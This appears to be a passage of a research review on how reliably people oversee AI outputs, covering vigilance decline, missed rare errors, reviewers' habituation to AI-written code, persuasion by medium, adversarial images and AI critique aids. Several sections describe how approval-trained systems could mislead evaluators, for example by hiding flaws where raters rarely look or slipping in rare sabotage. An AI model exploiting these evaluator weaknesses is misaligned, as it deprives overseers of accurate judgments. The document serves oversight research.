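In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer and report its occasional double steps. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), he found that performance clearly declined after the first half hour, whether the signals were visual or auditory. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect. In later experiments, at least half of the decline usually came within the first 15 minutes. A 30-minute session limit, like those in some listening-test standards, may therefore be too long to prevent much of the decline.

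People can miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from other items (lower sensitivity, or d′), become more reluctant to report anything, or stopped paying attention for a while. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations between the first and last parts of a session.

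| Task | Slow pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a sight or sound by itself | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Judging a sight or sound against a remembered standard | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Judging a letter, digit or other symbol by itself | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Judging a symbol against a remembered standard | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

(The number of conditions is in brackets. Some groups are too small to be informative.)

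A listener can detect a tone hidden in a burst of noise by judging that sound alone, but must remember the usual loudness to detect a tone that is slightly louder than usual. If relying on memory made fatigue worse, performance should decline more on the second task. The second task did become harder to sustain at a fast pace, but only to about the same degree as the first. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) also found that accuracy fell over time, with no overall difference between the two kinds of task.

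Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may not be real. Thomson and colleagues pointed out that people in many recent experiments almost never raise a false alarm, which distorts d′. Suppose an evaluator flags 95% of faulty outputs and 0.5% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 4.2. Later, the evaluator becomes more reluctant to flag outputs and flags 74% and 0.02%, which still gives a d′ of 4.2. In a test with only 100 sound outputs, the researcher will probably see no false alarms in either period. A common correction counts zero as half a false alarm, or 0.5%, so the calculated d′ drops to 3.2 although the evaluator is just as perceptive as before.

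Klein and Feltmate accept this problem but think it doesn't justify rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline in their task to a growing reluctance to report targets. People may start a session expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who flags fewer outputs will accept more faulty ones.

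### Passing signals and stable averages

Whether the signal lasts seems to matter more than whether people are watching or listening. Parasuraman classified earlier experiments in 1979 and concluded that the sense involved was unimportant. Broadbent concluded in a 1971 review that detection doesn't decline over a session if the signals persist. This would favor text, images and code. A reader whose mind wanders for ten seconds can continue from the same line, but a listener misses ten seconds of the recording and may not realize it.

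The comparison is indirect because vigilance experiments mostly use simple signals such as flashes and tones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that experts who screen complex images, by contrast, can look at each one until they choose to move on. They could still move on too soon, and so could a tired code reviewer.

The closest evidence for AI outputs is that Broukhim and colleagues' text and audio ratings did not drift. But a stable average can hide a large loss of accuracy. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 outputs before a break and 100 after it, and 20 in each batch are faulty. If the evaluator flags all 20 faulty outputs in the first batch, but 10 faulty and 10 sound ones in the second, the share flagged stays at 20% even though the evaluator has missed half the faults in the second batch.

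| | First 100 | Second 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The approval rate stays at 80% because the extra wrong rejections replace the correct ones. Broukhim and colleagues couldn't check for this because they collected preferences. A suitable experiment would place outputs with known errors early and late in each session, as text for some people and as audio for others.

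### Missing errors because they are rare

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammogram readers tested by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

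A better AI model makes errors rarer, so evaluators may catch a smaller share of them. At the miss rates in the baggage figures, evaluators checking 10,000 outputs would miss 350 of 5,000 errors if half the outputs were faulty, and 30 of 100 if 1% were. Fewer errors would still get through with the better model, but 30 is about four times the 7 that evaluators would miss if their miss rate stayed at 7%.

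A particular type of error can be much rarer than errors in general. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An evaluator who reliably catches common mistakes in a model's code could likewise miss the model's first attempt at sabotage.

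Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because their sensitivity falls. Demanding more evidence can be a sensible way to maximize overall accuracy. Suppose people miss 7% of faulty outputs and wrongly flag 7% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 3. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, a stricter standard of evidence has the following effects.

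| How much evidence the evaluator demands | Faulty outputs missed | Sound outputs flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as when half are faulty | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| More | 30% | 0.8% | 98.9% |
| The amount that maximizes accuracy | 53% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

So paying evaluators for overall accuracy would reward them for missing about half of the errors. A developer who cares more about missing faulty outputs than about false alarms needs to pay evaluators more for catching a fault than for approving a sound output.

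The effect also depends on feedback. People who learn after each item whether they were right soon discover that targets are rare and become reluctant to report them. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which this bias disappeared when people got no feedback. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to include milder cases as clear ones became scarce. If raters did the same with AI outputs, they might flag ever smaller faults as the model improved, and so keep reporting a similar number.

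But people also miss rare targets when they get no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Participants whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was present, so slow answers aren't necessarily careful. The evidence relies on self-reports, but it suggests that boredom contributes to the prevalence effect as well as to the vigilance decrement.

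The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that scattering test items with known targets through the task helped, but mostly with finding the type of target in those items. Planting one kind of error among the outputs an evaluator reviews might therefore do little to help them notice other rare kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

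Most of the research is about vision, and the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues covers only visual search. With still images, people may miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* instead attributes the misses in moving displays to a higher threshold for noticing the target. People may therefore miss rare errors for different reasons in video, where the footage sets the pace. Neither line of research compares rare errors in speech with the same errors in text.

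### Reviewers who approve more AI code over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for habituation in reviews of AI-written code on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months in 2025, and compares each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

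| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict.)

The number of comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This smaller increase is consistent with the same gradual trend, since averaging over each half smooths out the extremes. About 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues got longer.

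In the same projects, approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. AI-written changes didn't get smaller either.

The rival explanation is that the AI agents' code improved and deserved more approvals. Yu and colleagues analyzed four agents separately, all of which received updates during 2025, but had no measure of code quality to test this explanation. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule it out, because better AI models would also raise approvals only for AI-written code. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as thoroughly as before. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line with the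 same care will have less to comment on if the code contains fewer faults.

Their best evidence against the rival explanation is that approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas improvements from software updates should follow the date. But half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate experience from date for any one person. Many reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks, in which case the code would improve with the reviewer's experience.

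Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the wording of comments by the same 400 reviewers. The comments did not become significantly less specific, less varied or less likely to suggest an action, and their average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words. The reviewers did write fewer comments, possibly because they had stopped looking closely at some changes or because they found less to object to.

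Researchers could decide between the two explanations by giving new and experienced reviewers the same AI-written changes, some with planted bugs. If experienced reviewers accepted more of the bugs, improvements in the code could not explain the difference. The GitHub studies cover only code, so they can't show whether habituation is faster or slower in another medium. A similar experiment could follow content moderators or people who rate synthetic speech.

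### More code than people can review

Scrutiny can also fall because reviewers have too much to read, even if they remain just as skeptical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

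| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total grew to 3.1 times its original size while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had limited capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work went into quick approvals.

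Trust or distrust of AI doesn't explain this pattern well. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure misses defects that no one has found.

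*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of a sample of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects received no review. That figure is misleading by itself because many of these projects review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with both AI-written and human-written code, people took part in reviewing about 30% of AI-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. But only 6% of the AI-written pull requests were reviewed only by people, compared with 17% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error.

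Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organizations, including prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The share reviewed by a person fell mainly for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes, from about 50% to below 30%. Among projects active throughout the period, the share for these accounts fell only to about 40%.

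Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line almost everywhere. By June 2026, they were writing 36% as many per line on AI-written changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code, the total number of comments would be 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups, but it suggests that a similar amount of human commentary now covers nearly three times as much code. Some of the new code may be routine and need fewer comments.

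Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a remedy. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain without help from AI how it works. If the team couldn't explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until the team could. Repeated failures would bring stricter consequences.

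Because auditors would check only a sample, the cost would depend on how common failures were. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 99% chance takes 17 audits if f = 25% and 90 if f = 5%. No AI company has tried the proposal, and its standards for grading understanding are still untested. A team can understand its design well and still overlook a bug.

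## Which media make evaluators easiest to mislead

Evaluators make some mistakes because they are tired or hurried. Training can also shape an output until it causes a mistake, as happened with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp objects. Evaluators might therefore make few mistakes through fatigue or haste in a medium where training can still easily produce outputs that mislead them.

The earlier model of paired comparison shows how large the difference can be. An evaluator with no memory noise chooses correctly 92% of the time when the right output is better by Δ = 2. If wrong outputs also vary in how convincing they look, with a standard deviation of v = 1, the most convincing of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. It will therefore seem better than the right output by 0.5, and the evaluator will choose correctly only 36% of the time.

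### The argument for a narrow channel

One proposed defense, from Paul Christiano's early work on amplification, is to show the evaluator less. In amplification, an overseer solves a hard problem by splitting it into parts and delegating these to AI assistants that stand in for copies of the overseer. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, could turn an overseer against the task, and a corrupted copy could then pass the same input to others. If one input in 100,000 had this effect, a system that processed 100,000 inputs would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

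Christiano's remedy was to restrict what each overseer can receive. He speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸ combinations. At one message per second, a person could respond to all of them in a little over three years, so developers could in principle check every response in advance, but ordinary media allow far too many messages for that.

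| Message | Possible messages, as a power of ten |
|---|---|
| Two words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 8 |
| 25 pixels in 16 shades of gray | 30 |
| 50 words from the same vocabulary | 200 |
| A gray image of 100 × 100 pixels | 12,000 |
| One second of telephone-quality sound | 19,000 |
| One second of video made of 25 such images | 300,000 |

(The last three figures are rounded and assume no compression.)

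These counts exaggerate the differences between media, because most of the possible images and sounds are noise that people can't tell apart. But the counts show why the argument favors short text over long text, and any text over video.

The main reply is that a narrow channel also removes evidence that evaluators need to notice faults. Christiano partly agreed, conceding that overseers who saw only small pieces of a text would translate it less well. The comparison model can represent both effects. In the invented figures below, narrowing the channel cuts v from 1 to 0.25, which leaves less room for persuasion, but it may also reduce Δ.

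| Channel | Accuracy against a typical wrong output | Accuracy against the most convincing of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (Δ = 2, v = 1) | 92% | 36% |
| Narrow, with the evidence intact (Δ = 2, v = 0.25) | 92% | 83% |
| Narrow, with most of the evidence lost (Δ = 0.5, v = 0.25) | 64% | 46% |

In the last row, the narrow channel is still better against a highly persuasive output but much worse against ordinary mistakes. Whether narrowing the channel is worthwhile depends on how much evidence it preserves and how strongly the AI system is optimizing for approval.

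Christiano tried a game that might preserve the evidence, in which two debaters argue about a picture the judge can't see. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend this with simpler claims about lines and angles. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, but three rounds are very little evidence. The game also needs an opponent who can spot the false claim. In *FriendBench*, where nobody pointed anything out, people who had only the transcript could not tell friends from strangers at all.

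Experiments on persuasion suggest that people are harder to mislead when an assistant has fewer ways to communicate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for a wrong answer in the final trials. It persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation, but 17% of the time when it could give only a fixed hint. Even when people received feedback, an assistant that had been helpful earlier persuaded them of the wrong answer 67% of the time in conversation.

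In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems discuss British policy questions with people by text. The systems moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited replies to about 55 words and imposed a 92-second wait, the effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, and people felt that they had learned less.

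### Subtly altered images

An image can mislead through details the viewer hardly notices. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked which of two things each contained, such as a cat or a dog. Some pictures had a faint pattern designed to make image-recognition software give the wrong answer. As a control, others had the same pattern upside down. People did up to three versions of the task, which gave 91 sets of results. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the pattern the right way up. When neither answer was correct, more than half of people's choices matched the answer the pattern favored.

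*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect size for what appear to be the same 38 people and adds experiments without a time limit. The last column below shows Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

| Viewing time | Task | Effect of the alteration | d |
|---|---|---|---|
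| 63–71 milliseconds | Name the object | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with the control pattern | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | Name the animal (cat or dog) | Error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | Say which of two near-identical pictures looks more like something that neither shows | 52% chose the picture altered in that direction, compared with 50% by chance | 0.18 |

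Extra time therefore reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Elsayed and colleagues reported that their typical images did not fool people with unlimited viewing time. Most viewers in the second row, who were right 86.5% of the time, were not fooled either, but the alteration still caused some extra mistakes. The pattern may have caused some of these by hiding useful details.

The alteration in the last row was the faintest, changing each pixel by at most two levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Software was far more susceptible than people and chose the targeted picture 85.3% of the time. Across three experiments with 1,174 people and alterations of up to 16 levels, people chose the targeted picture about four to six percentage points more often than chance, on average.

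Pooling many raters would magnify even a two-point bias. If each of 1,001 independent raters has a 52% chance of choosing the altered picture, the majority will choose it about 90% of the time. This applies only when raters have no better reason to prefer either picture. The bias could matter for image generators trained on choices between very similar images, because raters would all lean the same way without knowing why.

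*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with software about altered images, and that agreement dropped almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the available answers. Veerabadran and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by asking two different questions about the same pair of pictures, and people's choices changed with the question. The alterations probably do influence people, but only slightly. An AI system could usually get a bad image approved more easily by hiding the flaw in the background, where viewers rarely look.

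### Video is more believable than text but only slightly more persuasive

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports the best test of whether video misleads people more than text. Its two experiments involved 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, including political advertisements and popular videos about COVID-19. For each clip, people either watched the video, read a transcript or received nothing. The transcripts contained every spoken word and described the important visual details.

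People rated whether the events had really happened, for example whether Bernie Sanders had said that public college should be free. They also rated how much they agreed with the message.

| Measure | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video compared with text | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | +0.08 | +0.11 |
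| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | +0.07 | +0.14 |

(All figures are in standard deviations.)

If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen viewer would believe in the event more strongly than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, and would agree with the message more strongly about 53% of the time. Every clip had a larger effect on belief than any clip had on agreement.

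The two measures correspond to different jobs for an evaluator. Someone checking whether a household robot cleaned a kitchen needs to know whether an event happened, and a convincing fake video could be more harmful than a false written report. Someone checking an argument for a policy needs to know whether the reasoning is sound, and video seems to add little. Viewers were right to believe that Sanders had made his speech, so the experiments show that video raises belief but don't measure how often it leads people to accept something false. Groh and colleagues provide more direct evidence of that risk, having found a higher false acceptance rate after pairing an actor's voice with genuine footage.

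A picture can also change what people base their judgment on. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* describes research by Druckman in which people who watched the Kennedy-Nixon debate on television relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who listened to it on the radio, although both groups heard the same words. An evaluator who watches a friendly synthetic presenter might similarly judge the presenter more and the explanation less. Ratings averaged across presenters could hide this effect, since appealing presenters would raise scores and irritating ones would lower them.

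### Spoken and written AI persuasion

Few experiments compare an AI system that speaks with one that writes. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to talk to one of four animated characters (a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman), type to a chatbot, or do neither. All five AI systems had the same facts about packaging, and each conversation lasted at least five minutes. Before and afterwards, participants chose between sustainable and ordinary products on a screen, without buying anything.

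All four characters increased sustainable choices more than the chatbot did, by 0.40 to 0.60 on the study's scale. Their advantage over no conversation was almost identical (0.40 to 0.61), which suggests that typing to the chatbot had hardly any effect on these choices. The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had a neutral identity. But the woman added a face, a voice and spoken conversation, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Only the whale also improved people's environmental attitudes compared with no conversation.

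Earlier studies do not consistently find that speech or animated characters influence people more. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a study in which text, voice and animated versions of the same system had similar effects. In another, an animated character made people feel that someone was present but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that GPT-5 could persuade people in both text and audio conversations. But only 32 people had the standard text conversation and 24 had the audio one, and the audio group also saw a transcript. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between media only if it is at least about 0.76 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, as found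 for political video, researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when the system had no instructions to persuade. Its comparison group had no conversation with AI, so the result doesn't show whether speech shifts opinions more than text does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people watched a human advocate in a video of up to a minute and others chatted with an AI system by text. Any difference between these groups could come from the medium, the speaker, the arguments or the chance to reply.

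### Length, formatting and confident tone in text

Text can seem better than it is, even without a face or voice. Readers in an experiment by Broukhim and colleagues rated longer chatbot answers more highly, and Hackenburg and colleagues' tests of restricted AI systems may help explain why. Shorter, slower messages lowered people's ratings of the system's arguments by 11.8 points out of 100, but their enjoyment by only 6.4. Because the researchers reduced length and speed together, they can't tell how much each contributed.

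The number of factual claims seems to matter more than the number of words. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. These are group averages, and they are much less useful for predicting what will persuade any one person.

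People were also very bad at noticing the false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Checking would have been difficult, since the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time would leave about 23 seconds for each. A long answer can therefore mislead an evaluator even if each false claim would be easy to check alone.

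Explanations also make evaluators easier to mislead. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received an AI-written explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors than those who had only the source document.

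In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the system provided sources. Training for approval could remove the contradictions that serve as a warning, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The evidence on whether a confident tone makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which words such as "absolutely" helped explain why an AI system was more persuasive than people. In their own experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than human persuaders did, and also fewer hedges such as "perhaps." Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. Moore and colleagues found that messages appealing to authority were slightly less persuasive, in both their small sample and 750 earlier debates. Neither analysis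 varied tone while keeping the argument the same, so confidence could still raise ratings of an otherwise identical answer.

Formatting could plausibly mislead evaluators in a similar way. A numbered list can make one weak point look like three separate reasons, and a table can make guesses look like measurements. None of these experiments changed an answer's formatting while keeping its words the same, so they can't show how large the effect is.

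### Which comparisons keep the content the same

| Comparison | Same content? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Political video and transcript (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Yes | Very little |
| Televised debate and radio debate (Druckman) | Same words | Viewers could see the candidates |
| Altered image and control (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Same picture | Only the faint pattern, within one medium |
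| Animated character and chatbot (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn) | Same facts, different words | Face, voice and spoken replies |
| Audio and text conversations (Moore and colleagues) | No | The system wrote new replies for each person |
| Full and restricted AI messages (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No | Length, speed and number of claims, all in text |
| Conversation and hint (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) | No | Length and the chance to reply |
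| Human video and AI chat (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) | No | Speaker, arguments and the chance to reply |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of changing the medium. They suggest that video makes people more certain that something happened and more attentive to the speaker, but has little effect on whether they accept the argument. The largest differences come from comparisons where the content also changed, so they can't support a ranking of media.

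Keeping the content the same across media is the right way to study honest error, but it may underestimate how easily an AI system could exploit a medium. A system trained to win approval for videos would go beyond reading out an essay and learn which camera angles, voices and cuts raters like. To measure this risk, researchers could train the same model for approval in each medium, with the same number of ratings, and compare how often people accept outputs that independent checks show to be wrong.

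## Whether AI aids and conversion to another medium help

OpenAI's researchers made the robot hand easier to judge by adding white lines to the scene. More general aids include converting an output to another medium, such as transcribing a recording, and having an AI system point out suspected faults, argue both sides of a question or judge the output itself. Each aid helps an evaluator who has limited time, memory or understanding, but it can also keep them from seeing some of the evidence.

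| Aid | Limit it mainly relieves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a recording | Memory and time | Tone, timing and faults in the sound |
| Caption of an image or video | Time | Anything the captioning model missed or made up |
| Contact sheet of video frames | Time and memory | Sound, movement and events between frames |
| Summary of a code change | Time and understanding | Behavior that the summary leaves out |
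| AI critique | Understanding and time | Faults that the critique doesn't mention |
| Debate between two models | Understanding | Faults that neither debater raises |
| AI judge with human spot checks | Time | Faults that the judge misses in outputs no person checks |

### Turning recordings, videos and code into something easier to read

Reading a transcript takes somewhat less time than listening to the recording. Five minutes of speech at 150 words a minute becomes 750 words, which take about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The larger benefit is that readers don't have to rely on memory. If they suspect that a podcast contradicts itself, they can search the transcript for every date. But they can't hear an impatient tone. Speech-recognition software can also get the words wrong. If it writes "fifteen milligrams" where the recording says "fifty," a reader could mistake a dangerous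 dose for a safe one.

A contact sheet puts frames from a video on one page, so a viewer can look over several minutes of footage at once. If it shows one frame every T seconds, an event lasting d seconds (d < T) has a d/T chance of appearing. With a frame every 15 seconds, a one-second event has about a 7% chance of appearing. Showing every one-second event requires a frame per second, or 300 frames for a five-minute video. Even those frames wouldn't show whether a speaker's lips match the voice.

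Captions add the risk that the AI system describes something that isn't there. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people scored and corrected AI-written captions of about 4,000 videos, most only a few seconds long. The captions averaged 4.4 out of 5 for camera work, which people had already labelled for the model, but 3.3 for where things were in the frame. One caption described three figure skaters when there were four, and another said that a diver's legs were bent when they were straight. Someone who read only the caption would have no reason to doubt either detail.

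A summary of a code change can show a reviewer where to look, but it may repeat the misunderstanding in the code. For example, a summary of the faulty cinema program would reassure the reviewer that it returns "NO" if the till doesn't contain enough change. Incomplete descriptions can also create false confidence, as they did for the programmers Kaufman and Murali studied.

Some of these problems are smaller if each statement points back to the original. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a prompt and the resulting video into short statements it can check, such as whether a door is open at a given moment. It reports when each violation occurs, so a person could go straight to the relevant frames. Its scores matched human ratings better than those of earlier automatic evaluators. To achieve this, the software discards violations that people would probably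 consider negligible. That makes sense for predicting ratings but is risky for oversight, because people most need help with faults they wouldn't notice themselves.

### AI critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) reports an early test of whether AI critiques help people find errors. Reviewers listed the faults in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. Some reviewers also saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

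| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| AI-written summaries in which reviewers found a fault | 54% | 78% |

The AI critiques added little to reviewers' time and didn't lead them to report many more false faults, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect some flawed answers without being able to describe the flaw, so a model's lack of criticism is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

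*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find faults in AI-written programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, which other contractors then reviewed. The reviewers could run each program and typically spent about 50 minutes on it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, even though the contractors who wrote the bugs tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss. For bugs that AI systems had produced naturally, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

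CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough but contained fewer false claims. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, which suggests that CriticGPT largely determined which faults they considered. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread across many parts of a large project.

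In another test, CriticGPT reviewed mostly non-code answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who checked the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave an equally low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Part of this difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

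False warnings become more of a burden as errors become rarer. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the critic gives 45 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so 19% of its warnings are correct. If only 1% are faulty, that share drops to 4%. An evaluator who has dismissed dozens of false warnings in a row may well dismiss the next correct one.

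### Human critiques of AI-written video captions

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, AI systems wrote criticisms and people decided which to keep. *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI*, Lin's (2026) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, includes a video captioning method called CHAI that reverses these roles. People label easily overlooked features, such as a slight camera shake, and an AI model drafts a caption from the labels and the video. A trained person watches the video and explains in a critique what is wrong with the caption and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the caption, and the person revises the critique if mistakes remain. One round was enough for 95% of captions.

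This division of labor saves people from composing hundreds of words, which leaves them more time to check details. Cen and colleagues report that the process took about 15 minutes per video and produced captions averaging 405 words. Online workers who wrote captions from scratch took about as long but produced only 110 words, with more errors. However, those workers had no training, while the CHAI annotators were mostly video professionals who had passed several exams and trained for one and a half to three months. The 15 minutes also appear to leave out the initial labelling. The comparison therefore tests the whole system and can't show how much of the improvement comes from writing critiques instead of captions.

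Cen and colleagues also tested whether AI could write the critiques. They trained a small model on critiques from different sources, then measured how often it preferred a corrected caption to the faulty draft.

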